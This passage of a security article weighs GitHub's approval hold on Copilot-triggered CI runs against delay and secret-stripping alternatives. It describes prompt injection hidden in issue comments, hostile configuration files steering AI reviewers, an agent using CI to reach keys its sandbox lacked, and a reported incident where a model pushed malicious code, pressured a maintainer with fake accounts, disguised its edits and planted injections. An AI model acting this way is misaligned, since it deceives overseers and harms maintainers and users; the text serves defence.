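3. The project trusts the person who asked for the change, but that person did not write the code and may not have read it.
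4. Someone the project trusts should therefore look at the code before it executes.

Supporters want to hold every run because each push brings new code. Even if most agents, like most outside contributors, aren't malicious, a single run that leaks a publishing key can harm everyone who installs the software, whereas a needless hold delays some test results. The case is stronger for Copilot than for strangers in one respect, because its runs can reach secrets that a stranger's `pull_request` runs on a public project cannot.

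### Code the agent has already run

One objection is that Copilot has often run the project's tests before it opens the pull request. If the code did no harm in the agent's environment, running it again in CI might seem safe.

However, Copilot works behind a firewall, while the project's runner may have a publishing key and an open internet connection. A test that looks for a key and tries to send it to an outside server would fail to send it from behind the firewall but succeed on the runner. The test could also do nothing until it found a key, so an uneventful first run would reveal little.

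Without a hold, an agent could also use the project's workflows to get around the limits of its own environment. If it has no access to the publishing key, it can write a test that reads the key and push it to its branch. The project's runner will then run the test with the access the agent lacked. The hold gives a person a chance to stop this. The objection is much stronger for a project whose workflows have no secrets and only a read-only token, because the second run then gives the code little access it didn't already have.

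### Changes to workflow files

Workflow files deserve special attention because they help determine what a run can access. A malicious test can normally take only the credentials its job already has, but an edited workflow on Copilot's branch can reference another secret, request broader permissions for GITHUB_TOKEN or send the job to a self-hosted runner before anyone merges it. The agent might make such a change without intending harm, for example by broadening a token's permissions to get rid of an error message.

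Agents change CI configuration fairly often. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied pull requests by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and found that 2,383 of 33,580, about 7%, changed CI configuration. Nearly 97% of the changes to CI files were for GitHub Actions. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 3.25%, but that is the share of changed files written in YAML, a format used for many other kinds of settings as well as workflows.

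Many of these edits are in pull requests made for another purpose. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts almost the same collection of pull requests by task and puts only 411 of 33,549 in the CI category. Even if all 411 changed a CI file, more than four-fifths of the pull requests that changed one were in another category, such as new features or bug fixes. An approver who relies on the title will often not expect a workflow change. Both analyses cover agents' work from 2025 in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, so the rate may be different now.

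Workflow runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the pull request changed GitHub Actions files (75.6% and 74.9%), and Ghaleb suggests that most CI changes may not need extra scrutiny. But a successful run doesn't show that a workflow is secure, since one that builds the program correctly and also leaks a key will still pass.

A project could hold only the 7% of pull requests that change CI files. Supporters of a full hold would object that the other 93% can also contain dangerous code, for example in a test or a Makefile.

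### Text from strangers

Suppose a stranger wrote the issue about slow search results that the developer assigned to Copilot. Copilot has to read the issue, and language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell the two apart. The stranger can include a sentence in the issue meant to change what the agent does, which is called prompt injection.

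The developer might never see that sentence, because it can be hidden in an HTML comment. GitHub does not display these notes in a page's source text, but an agent that reads the source receives them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue that someone opened in July 2026 on the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The issue looked like an ordinary bug report to a maintainer, but a hidden comment told the agent that checks the project's issues for duplicates to copy its GITHUB_TOKEN to a place where a later step might reveal it.

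Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI systems. They found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that projects use to sort issues, review code or run CI tasks. One in five named the target's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied the project's workflow. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed the HTML comments.

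This is weak support for holding every run, judged by how often a typical issue contains an attack. But for issues and pull requests, the search covered only text in HTML comments, so it would have missed an instruction in visible text or on a web page that the agent opened while working. The average also matters less to a popular project, which an attacker might target to get its publishing key.

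AIShellJack, a set of tests from 2025, gives more direct evidence that hostile text can steer coding assistants. Liu and colleagues put malicious instructions in the rule files that tell an assistant how to work on a project. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that this got GitHub Copilot and Cursor to execute malicious commands up to 84% of the time. Those assistants were running in a developer's code editor, so the figure can't be applied directly to Copilot cloud agent. The tests do show that an agent can follow a hostile file even when the developer using it has done nothing wrong.

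### Prompt injection in live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real GitHub Actions workflows in temporary repositories that they owned. They tested AI tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline that reviewed pull requests or handled issues. They combined eleven attacks with different tools to make 23 scenarios, and ran each scenario five times with every model they tried in it. In 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded against at least one model.

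| Result of the attack | Scenarios tried | Scenarios in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exposed a credential | 10 | 5 |
| The tool's review missed a planted security flaw | 6 | 5 |
| The tool revealed the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| The tool ran up the owner's bill for using the model | 4 | 4 |

The most serious attacks used configuration files, which the tools load as guidance from the project's owner. A stranger could add one in a pull request, and the tool would follow it while reviewing that pull request. Seven of nine models followed such files, including the newest Gemini model in the study. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study resisted them.

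These tools work inside the pipeline and read somebody else's pull request, whereas Copilot writes the pull request and the workflows run afterward. The 15 successes therefore don't show how often a coding agent will produce harmful code. The study is more relevant to the hold when a project uses both kinds of agent. If the coding agent adds a bad configuration file, an AI reviewer in the project's workflows might follow it as soon as the run starts.

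Isbarov and colleagues studied fully automatic review, so they did not test run approval as a defense. But they argue that refusing approval would block every attack, because the AI tool would never start, and that granting it would restore the full risk. On GitHub, this is true only for some triggers. Eight of the 15 successful scenarios used `pull_request`, which the hold covers. Five used `pull_request_target` and two used `issue_comment`, and the hold covers neither for forks. The `pull_request_target` scenarios include all the successful attacks on Google's tool, which the researchers had switched to that trigger so that it could use secrets on pull requests from forks.

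### An agent that attacked without being told to

An agent can also submit malicious code without a stranger asking it to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

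According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When someone publicly challenged a malicious pull request, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left prompt injections where it expected other AI systems to read them.

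The maintainer refused to merge the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the refusal would have come too late if a workflow had already run the code with access to a publishing key. Supporters of the hold want a person to make a similar judgment before the code runs. AISI also warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which is a reason to ask how carefully people approve runs.

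The test was very different from ordinary coding work. AISI gave the agents a hacking challenge with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack while fixing a search function. But AISI had not asked the model to deceive anyone, and in some runs it behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

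In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with simulated tools to see what would stop the model. They edited its summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

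The written prohibition helped a great deal, but the model could still ignore it. Supporters of a hold see this as a good reason to have a control outside the model. An agent cannot get past GitHub's hold by ignoring it, as long as it has no credential that can approve its own runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer. Those newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fake.

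### Trusting the person who asked

Only people with write access can give Copilot work, but supporters of the hold think the project's trust in those people shouldn't automatically extend to the agent's code. A developer who asks for faster search results has agreed to the goal, but not to a particular test or new dependency that the agent chose along the way. GitHub's rule is fairly mild, since it requires only that someone who has had the chance to read the code approve the run, and that can be the same developer.

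An agent's record is also a poor reason to exempt it. By default, GitHub exempts people who work from forks after one merged contribution, which assumes that the same person will make the next one. But a company can replace the model behind an agent's account overnight. In the simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A project that had only the account's history would not have known about that improvement. Even if the model stays the same, the next issue it reads may contain a prompt injection.

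The harder objection is that GitHub doesn't hold a colleague's push, even when nobody else has read the code. A colleague can make mistakes, and an attacker who steals a colleague's account can do as much damage as a compromised agent. Supporters can reply that the project chose this person and can ask them to explain a strange change. A colleague is also unlikely to obey a hidden comment in an issue, since they would normally never see it. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two differently, although a colleague's push still carries some risk.

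The reply fails when the colleague uses an agent. If a developer pushes Claude Code's fix for the slow search without reading it, GitHub starts the runs, even though the agent may have read the same hostile issue that Copilot would have. By the supporters' reasoning, those runs should wait too. GitHub can't use accounts to decide which runs to hold unless developers push agents' work from an account whose runs it holds. The alternative is to hold everyone's runs, as Azure Pipelines can, but that would also delay tests of code that people wrote themselves.

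## The case for letting agent runs start at once

The main argument against the hold is that it delays the tests. If Copilot finishes a change at midnight, the project's workflows may wait until morning. Until then, Copilot can't use CI results to correct its work, and the reviewer has a change that the project's CI hasn't tested. GitHub made the hold optional in March 2026 for projects that want to "iterate more quickly, despite the risks."

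People who want runs to start at once can accept that running an agent's code carries some risk and still think that getting test results quickly matters more to their project than reviewing the code first.

### Tests as the agent's feedback

A coding agent usually improves its work by making a change, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again. If it can't run the tests, it has to guess whether its change works.

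In May 2025, on the day Copilot's agent launched, Microsoft's .NET team began using it on dotnet/runtime, the repository for the core of the .NET programming platform. The agent's firewall blocked packages that the build needed, and nobody had told the agent how to build the project, so it submitted code it could not compile. Excluding pull requests that were still open, 38.1% of those Copilot opened before the team first fixed this setup were merged, compared with 69% of those it opened later.

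The improvement probably had other causes too. Copilot opened only 24 pull requests there in all of May 2025, so the early group was small. The models also got better, and the team learned which tasks to assign. Microsoft still considers better preparation the main cause, but the team had fixed the agent's own environment, which GitHub's hold doesn't affect. The result is good evidence that an agent needs to run tests, but weaker evidence that it needs the project's CI to run them.

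CI matters more when the agent's environment can't reproduce it. Copilot was working on Linux, but dotnet/runtime also has to work on Windows, macOS, phones and several kinds of processor. The project's CI tests dozens of configurations, and Microsoft warns that code that succeeds in the agent's environment won't necessarily succeed in CI. For a change to Windows code, CI may be the first place the code compiles. If those runs have to wait, the agent can't check such a change in the meantime. The project's figures don't measure the effect of GitHub's hold, though, because the project runs at least some of its CI on Azure Pipelines.

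Even if the runs start at once, a person usually has to tell Copilot about a failure. In GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), the developer does this with a comment such as "@copilot Fix the failing tests". GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a button on the failed run's log page that has the same effect. Microsoft lists relaying failures to the agent among the things that slowed platform-specific work.

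With the hold off, the developer would still have to ask Copilot to fix a failure, but wouldn't have to approve the runs that test the fix.

The wait is likely to be longest when developers use agents outside working hours. Copilot opened 144 of its 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime on weekends, and Microsoft describes assigning an issue before bed and having a pull request to review in the morning. If the workflows start at once, the developer also has test results by morning, instead of having to approve the runs and then wait for them.

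### Reviewers want tests first

Reviewers also use test results to decide which pull requests to spend time on. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. 66.5% said they required passing CI or tests before starting a detailed review of an AI-authored pull request, making this the most common requirement, ahead of a clear description of the change (56.9%). About 40% said they were more likely to postpone or skip a review if CI was failing and nobody had tried to fix it.

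GitHub asks someone to inspect the change before the tests run, but two-thirds of these reviewers want the tests to pass before they inspect it, so the tests will never run if everyone waits for results.

A reviewer can break the circle by skimming the change for anything dangerous, starting the tests and coming back later for the detailed review. But this means visiting the same pull request twice, and the code may not even compile on the first visit. If the tests fail, Copilot will change the code and the reviewer will have to look again. That is a lot of extra work for people who already have more to review. In the survey, 77.8% reported that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

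The survey doesn't suggest that reviewers would let tests replace their own review. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept an AI-generated change without further explanation if CI had passed. For simple cleanup, 73.6% said they were likely or very likely to, compared with 19.7% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 5.4% for security-sensitive code. The survey asked about review in general, so it doesn't show how many respondents would object to having to approve a run before it starts.

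Delaying CI might also lead reviewers to run the code on their own computers. One respondent reported routinely doing this with AI-generated changes, because such changes can pass CI and still fail in unusual cases. A reviewer without CI results has even more reason to do it. A malicious test could do more harm on a developer's laptop than on a disposable GitHub machine, because the laptop may hold personal credentials and have access to a company network.

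### Held runs in GitHub's own repository

GitHub has had this problem in one of its own projects, gh-aw, which is software for running AI agents inside GitHub Actions. The project's repository is public, and Copilot opens many of the pull requests. An automated workflow there regularly publishes reports on Copilot's "sessions".

Some of the numbers look very bad. According to *Daily Copilot Agent Session Analysis* (2026), 49 of the 50 sessions sampled on May 24 ended as `action_required`, the status GitHub gives a held run. In the next day's analysis, the figure was 48 of 50 and no sessions succeeded. The figure was 48 of 50 again on June 3.

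These numbers overstate how much of Copilot's work the hold stopped, because the reports count each workflow run as a session. One push by Copilot can produce one session for its own work and several more for the workflows that respond to the push. On June 3, Copilot's own two sessions both succeeded, after about 14 and 16 minutes. The other 48 were runs waiting for approval, and that day's report calls the low completion rate "a denominator effect". On May 25, the two sessions in which Copilot did any work failed after seven or eight minutes, and the hold doesn't explain those failures.

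Many of the held runs weren't tests. On May 24, two workflows named Agentic Commands and Q accounted for 30 of the 50 sessions, and neither is among the project's five CI workflows. The June 3 sample covered only 54 minutes, so a few pushes to one branch could dominate that day's figure. On May 23, only 28% of sessions were held.

An analysis of June 1–15, which concentrated on the five CI workflows, found that 15 of 50 sampled sessions were waiting for approval. On one branch, Copilot had pushed three times in a row and left 11 held runs, and the pull request was still open without CI results. On another, a single push had left five runs waiting.

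The analysis concludes that Copilot was pushing changes without test results, and it recommends approving Copilot's runs automatically. Software generated this analysis too, using only the final status of each session, which doesn't show whether Copilot had run the tests in its own environment before pushing. The analysis also attributed the holds to the rule for first-time contributors, but GitHub has a separate setting for Copilot.

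The May 25 report recommends checking whether the holds were intentional. More than two months earlier, GitHub had introduced a way to turn them off. Even a GitHub project with a daily report on the problem seems to have left the default in place.

### Why studies of agent pull requests miss the wait

The May 24 report recommends counting held runs separately from failures, since a held run hasn't tested anything. Studies of agents' CI results generally haven't done this, so they provide little evidence about the hold's drawbacks.

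Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, collected 71,241 workflow runs from pull requests by five coding agents. They kept the 61,837 that had succeeded or failed and dropped 9,404, about 13%. The dropped runs would include any still waiting for approval, along with canceled and skipped runs. The paper doesn't break this group down, so 9,404 is an upper limit on the number still waiting. If someone approved a run after a day's wait, it would count as an ordinary success or failure, and the delay would not show up.

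The hold may also have affected the comparison between agents. Shah and colleagues report that 93% of Copilot's runs succeeded, compared with 77% of Devin's. GitHub held Copilot's runs for part of the period they studied, but it has no such rule for Devin. If people approved Copilot's runs only when a change looked finished, they would have kept some early failures out of the data. The difference could just as well come from the agents' abilities or the projects that used them.

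Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied pull requests by Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Codex. They list `action_required` as one of seven possible conclusions for a check, but in their analysis of merged pull requests, they count CI as successful only if every check's conclusion is "success", and as a failure otherwise. A pull request with four passed checks and one waiting for approval would therefore count as a failure, just as if a test had found a bug.

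They also found that many people merged agents' work when no checks had run. This happened in 19.1% of pull requests merged by less active contributors and 11.2% of those merged by a project's core developers. Some of these may have been Copilot pull requests that people merged while the runs were still waiting, since a held run has no jobs and so produces no results. Others may have come from projects with no CI. If the hold leads people to merge untested code, it has a drawback beyond delay, but the study can't show how often this happens.

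To measure the delay itself, researchers would need to know when GitHub created each held run and when somebody approved it, but neither paper reports these times.

### An example of the delay

Without such measurements, an invented example can show how the wait adds up. Suppose Copilot needs four pushes to get a change right and must see the CI result of each push before making the next. CI takes ten minutes, and a developer takes 90 minutes to notice and approve each push. If runs start at once, the four rounds take 40 minutes. With the hold, each round takes 100 minutes, so all four take 400 minutes (6 hours and 40 minutes).

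| Arrangement | Time in CI | Time waiting for approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pushes, runs start at once | 40 minutes | None | 40 minutes |
| Four pushes, 90-minute wait for each | 40 minutes | 360 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Four pushes, 90-minute wait, CI twice as fast | 20 minutes | 360 minutes | 380 minutes |
| Four pushes, 10-minute wait for each | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
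| Two pushes, 90-minute wait for each | 20 minutes | 180 minutes | 200 minutes |

These totals leave out the time Copilot spends writing code and the time a person takes to tell it about a failure. In the second row, nine-tenths of the time is spent waiting for someone to approve a run. Faster CI hardly reduces the total, but approving within ten minutes saves more than five hours. The approvals may take the developer only a few minutes.

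Four pushes is plausible. In dotnet/runtime, about 37% of merged Copilot pull requests had at least four more commits after the first human comment, although one push can contain several commits. The 90-minute wait is a guess. The actual wait would be shorter if the developer is watching the pull request and much longer if they have gone home.

Six extra hours would also matter more in some projects than in others. The median merged Copilot pull request in dotnet/runtime took about two days, so some of the wait for approval might have overlapped with time when nobody would have looked at the pull request anyway. In a newer and much smaller repository that Microsoft also studied, the median was 17.4 hours, and six hours would be about a third of that.

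### The switch GitHub added in March 2026

Before the switch existed, one developer complained on GitHub's community forum that the hold had broken a process meant to test each pull request as soon as it was ready for review. The developer couldn't understand why Copilot still needed approval after the project had merged its earlier work, or why approving one version didn't cover the next. Others replied that GitHub had designed the hold this way for security and that there was no way to turn it off for Copilot alone.

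In March 2026, GitHub added an option to let workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. An administrator can turn off "Require approval for workflow runs" in the repository's settings, under "Copilot" and then "Cloud agent". Write access alone isn't enough to change this setting.

GitHub warns beside the setting that turning it off may let "unreviewed code written by Copilot" write to the repository or access its secrets. The setting does not limit what the runs can access.

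GitHub's automatic security checks on Copilot's code still run by default. Administrators can disable those too, partly so that Copilot can work faster. A project that turned off both the checks and the approval requirement would get results sooner, but its workflows would run the code without a prior automatic check or human review.

The setting applies to a single repository, so a company can choose differently for each one. It could let Copilot's runs start at once in its documentation repository, where the workflows only check links and spelling, and keep the hold in a repository that publishes a widely used package. An administrator can make more repositories suitable for immediate runs by removing secrets from their test workflows before turning off the hold.

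The argument for starting at once is strongest when a project's workflows have nothing worth stealing and its CI tests things Copilot can't test itself. If the workflows can reach a publishing key and Copilot can run nearly all the same tests in its own environment, the project would be taking a serious risk to get results that Copilot mostly has already.

### Getting results sooner with the hold on

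A team can keep the hold and have Copilot test more before it pushes. GitHub says Copilot is more likely to produce good pull requests if it can build and test its changes in its own environment. These tests don't need approval, so Copilot can fix a simple mistake without waiting for anyone.

GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains how a project can use a setup file to install the tools it needs, choose a more powerful machine, or run Copilot on Windows instead of Linux. For a project that mainly supports Windows, running Copilot there could remove much of the need to wait for CI.

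To let Copilot build its project, Microsoft's .NET team had to open the firewall to the sites that supplied its packages and write build instructions. At first, the team also made Copilot build the whole project at the start of every task, which took about 20 minutes even if someone only wanted a comment reworded. In January 2026, the team let Copilot decide when a build was necessary, and small requests that had taken at least half an hour then took minutes.

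Making the agent's environment more like CI can also make it less safe. GitHub lets projects run Copilot on their own machines, which may be inside a company network, and each site a team allows through the firewall is another place the agent's code can contact. A team that copies its CI credentials into this environment to make more tests work would recreate the problem the hold was meant to prevent, and those runs would start without anyone's approval.

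Developers can also reduce the delay by asking Copilot for several changes at once. GitHub recommends that reviewers submit all their comments together so that Copilot works on the whole review instead of each comment separately. If Copilot then makes one push instead of four, the developer has one set of runs to approve. GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a "Fix batch with Copilot" button that does something similar for comments from GitHub's automated reviewer.

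Batching corrections works well when they are small and unrelated, such as renaming a variable and adding a missing test. It works less well when each correction depends on the last one passing CI, because Copilot might build three changes on top of a mistake that CI would have found after the first. A larger batch also gives the approver more code to check.

Teams can also agree on who watches for held runs. In the example above, cutting the wait from 90 minutes to 10 saves more time than halving the number of pushes. A team can realistically respond that fast during working hours, but not overnight unless it lets software approve runs.

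### Why switching to `pull_request_target` is unsafe

One forum reply suggested another way around the hold: changing the workflow's trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`. This is much more dangerous than the March 2026 switch, though it might seem like a quick fix for Copilot because GitHub doesn't make outside contributors' runs wait under that trigger.

If the team changes only the trigger, to `pull_request_target`, an ordinary checkout step fetches the project's existing code, so the tests can pass without running Copilot's change. To test the change, the workflow would have to fetch and run the pull request's code, which is the "pwn request" mistake.

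The new trigger would also apply to everyone else's pull requests, so a stranger's code could run with access to the project's secrets without anyone approving it. GitHub's newer restrictions on the trigger would stop some of these workflows but not all, especially in private repositories. The March 2026 switch doesn't create this risk because it applies only to Copilot.

The same reply suggested starting the tests on `push` instead. This may not avoid the wait, because in 2025 GitHub applied the hold to events authored by Copilot, without limiting it to pull requests. If it did work, Copilot's code would run unreviewed with the same access as before, while the approval setting still appeared to be on. A maintainer who checked that setting could easily think someone reviewed Copilot's code before it ran.

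Another suggestion was to relax the approval rules for forks. That would let more strangers' code run without approval and wouldn't help with Copilot, whose branches are inside the repository.

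## The case for removing what a run could steal

A project can also run an agent's code immediately but give it access to nothing worth stealing. If a test job has no secrets and its GITHUB_TOKEN can only read a public repository, a malicious test can't publish a release or change the project's files, even if nobody reviewed it first. People who favor this approach argue that only jobs that need credentials should require approval.

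### How GitHub limited Dependabot

GitHub took this approach with Dependabot, its bot for updating dependencies, shortly before it introduced the hold for first-time contributors. A Dependabot pull request may change only one version number but bring in code that nobody on the project has read. Dependabot also pushes to branches inside the repository, as Copilot does, so a malicious package could have read the project's secrets once the tests started.

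In March 2021, GitHub began treating workflow runs triggered by Dependabot as if they came from a fork. The runs got a read-only token and no secrets in both public and private repositories, regardless of the project's settings. Any workflow that tried to write to the repository failed. GitHub suggested `pull_request_target` for projects that needed more access and warned about its risks.

After a lot of user feedback, GitHub relaxed the rule in October 2021 by letting workflow files request write permissions for Dependabot's runs. The token stayed read-only by default. In November, GitHub began giving these runs a separate set of secrets, called Dependabot secrets. A project could store the password for a private package registry there without exposing its publishing key. In December, GitHub tightened some less common cases. For example, it withheld secrets and write access from runs that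 Dependabot triggered through deployment events.

GitHub's guide to using Dependabot with Actions describes the same basic arrangement, with a token that is read-only by default and no access to the project's ordinary Actions secrets. Since July 2026, Dependabot has also waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, which gives other people time to notice malware. Security updates are exempt from the wait.

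Dependabot shows that a bot can get test results quickly without access to a publishing key. Its changes are predictable, so the main danger is the package it brings in, which can't rewrite the workflow file before the run starts. A coding agent is harder to restrict in this way because it can rewrite that file. If a hidden instruction in an issue leads Copilot to add a line requesting write access, the run will start with that access.

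### What each measure takes away

GitHub doesn't reduce the privileges of Copilot's runs, so a project has to reduce them with its own settings. The simplest is the `permissions` section of a workflow file. Once the file sets any permission, the run's token loses every permission the file doesn't mention. A test job with only `contents: read` can't push commits, alter releases or approve pull requests.

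Permissions apply to a whole job, however, so every step in it gets the same access. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job that checks the formatting of text files in a pull request. One of its three actions needs permission to write to pull requests to post its findings. Another only lists the changed files, but an attacker who took control of it could use the same permission to approve the pull request.

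Moazen and colleagues built a modified runner that keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each request against a policy for that step. In jobs with excessive permissions, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. It slowed steps by 7.9% on average. It works only on self-hosted runners, so a project that uses GitHub's machines would have to put steps that need different permissions into separate jobs.

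A project can store a secret in a GitHub environment that requires approval. A job that uses the environment then waits, without the secret, until one of the named reviewers approves it. This is also a hold, but it stops one job instead of the whole run. GitHub designed environments for deployments, but workflows can now use them without automatically creating a deployment, so environments can also protect test credentials. After moving a secret, the project has to delete the original, because an edited workflow could still use the old copy.

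Some projects can avoid storing a secret. With OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity, GitHub issues a job a signed token that identifies the workflow. A cloud service checks the token and gives the job temporary credentials. GitHub says that npm, PyPI and several other package indexes support a version of this called trusted publishing. A thief can't use these credentials weeks later, but malicious code in the job can use them until they expire. The project should therefore tell the cloud service which branches or environments to accept tokens from.

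Read-only caches guard against cache poisoning. In June 2026, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for workflows started by events such as `pull_request_target` and `issue_comment`. If one of these workflows tries to save files there, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. Projects that need those files in the cache can save them from another workflow, such as one that runs on pushes to main.

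Disposable runners hold no files from earlier runs, and an attacker can't keep using a machine after GitHub deletes it. For self-hosted runners in `pull_request_target` workflows, GitHub advises projects to restrict access to internal systems and not to reuse the machine's environment between runs.

Limits on outbound traffic can stop code from sending a secret away, though the code can still read it. GitHub's firewall for Actions, which is in technical preview, records outgoing connections but does not yet block them. Even a strict firewall has to let a run contact GitHub. In a 2026 attack that Moazen and colleagues describe, malicious packages used the job's write permission to save stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

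These measures differ in how well they withstand an agent that edits the workflow file on its own branch.

| Measure | What it takes from the run | Can an edit to the workflow file undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token permissions | The ability to change the repository | Yes, the file can request write access |
| Secrets in an environment that requires approval | The secrets, until a person approves the job | No, if the project has deleted any copies outside the environment |
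| Short-lived cloud credentials | A key that works long after the job ends | No, but the file can request credentials if the cloud service accepts that branch |
| No write access to the default branch's cache | A way to plant files for later runs on main | No, a `pull_request` run can only write to its own cache |
| Disposable runners | Leftover files and lasting access to the machine | Yes, if the file can select a self-hosted runner |
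| Limits on outbound traffic | A way to send out what the code finds | Yes, if a workflow step sets the limits; no, if the network does |

The token is the biggest gap for Copilot. A project can require a review before anyone pushes to its main branch, but a write token might still let malicious code alter a release or a package. Agents that work from forks of public repositories avoid this problem, because GitHub limits the token's permissions and ignores requests for more. GitHub could do the same for Copilot's branches, as it did for Dependabot's between March and October 2021, but it chose the approval step instead.

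### A test job that starts at once and another that waits

Suppose the project with the slow search has ordinary tests and one test that sends queries to a cloud search service. Only the cloud test needs a key. If a single job runs everything, any malicious test in it could read that key. The project can split the work into two jobs:

```yaml
on: pull_request

permissions:
  contents: read

jobs:
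  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: make test

  cloud-test:
    needs: test
    environment: cloud-tests
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: make cloud-test
        env:
          SEARCH_KEY: ${{ secrets.SEARCH_KEY }}
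```

The file works only if an administrator also creates the `cloud-tests` environment, stores the key there and requires someone's approval. The environment's branch rules must also allow pull request runs, or GitHub will reject the job instead of asking for approval. The administrator also has to turn off the hold for Copilot, because the hold stops the whole run and would delay both jobs.

| | `test` | `cloud-test` |
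|---|---|---|
| When it starts | As soon as Copilot pushes | After `test` passes and a reviewer approves |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Can read the repository's contents | Can read the repository's contents |
| Secrets | None | `SEARCH_KEY` |
| Cache | Can write to the pull request's own cache | Can write to the pull request's own cache |
| Internet connection | Open, unless the project restricts it | Open, unless the project restricts it |

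With `needs: test`, GitHub doesn't ask for approval until the ordinary tests have passed. This suits the many reviewers who want test results before they read a change. If Copilot's first three pushes fail the ordinary tests, nobody has to approve anything until the fourth.

By default, the checkout action stores the token in a file so that later commands can use it, according to GitHub's *Checkout v7*. Setting `persist-credentials` to `false` prevents this, but it is only an extra precaution because the runner still has the token in memory, and attackers have stolen credentials from there before. Read-only permissions limit the damage if someone steals the token.

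If Copilot edits the file so that `test` reads `SEARCH_KEY`, the job will receive an empty value, because the key exists only in the environment. If Copilot adds the environment to `test`, that job will wait for approval too. But if Copilot changes `contents: read` to `contents: write`, GitHub will grant write access and start the job. GitHub's setting for Copilot is either on or off, so a project can't use it to hold only the runs on pull requests that change a workflow file.

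Once a reviewer approves `cloud-test`, Copilot's code can read the key. The reviewer still has to look at the code, and the project should use a key that works only on test data.

In a private repository, the source code may itself be worth stealing. The `test` job has to download that code, so even with a read-only token and no secrets, a malicious test could send all of it to an outside server. To prevent this, a company would also need to restrict the runner's internet connection.

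### Checkout v7

GitHub added two controls in 2026 that keep dangerous combinations of code and privileges from running. Version 7 of its checkout action, released in June, blocks `pull_request_target` workflows from fetching a fork's pull request code. It also blocks `workflow_run` workflows from fetching that code if a pull request triggered the earlier run. The action identifies the code by the fork's name, the pull request's reference or the ID of the pull request's latest commit.

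A workflow can still download the same code with an ordinary `git` command, and the action doesn't block the pattern in `issue_comment` workflows. Projects can turn the protection off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it. The protection also doesn't cover Copilot's branches, which are inside the repository.

GitHub was due to extend the protection to older supported versions on July 16, but postponed the date the day before. Those versions had it by July 30, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Version 1 is an exception and will not get it.

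Workflows that use a general version, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, received the change automatically, but someone must update those that use an exact commit. GitHub recommends exact commits for actions from outside developers because an attacker can't change the code behind them. A project that uses exact commits for every action is safer from that kind of attack but may lack the new checkout protection until someone updates the reference.

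### Workflow execution protections

The other control lets administrators decide who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. It was in public preview at the end of July and is now generally available. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, GitHub checks the administrator's rules before starting a run, so an attacker can't get around them by editing the workflow file. In its March 2026 plans, GitHub argued that a central policy was easier to audit than settings spread across workflow files.

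Actor rules set which users, roles and GitHub Apps may trigger workflows, and whether Copilot and Dependabot may. Event rules set which events may trigger them. A company could exclude Copilot in repositories that publish software but allow it in those that contain only documentation. It can also restrict other agents that connect through a GitHub App, even though GitHub has no special hold for them.

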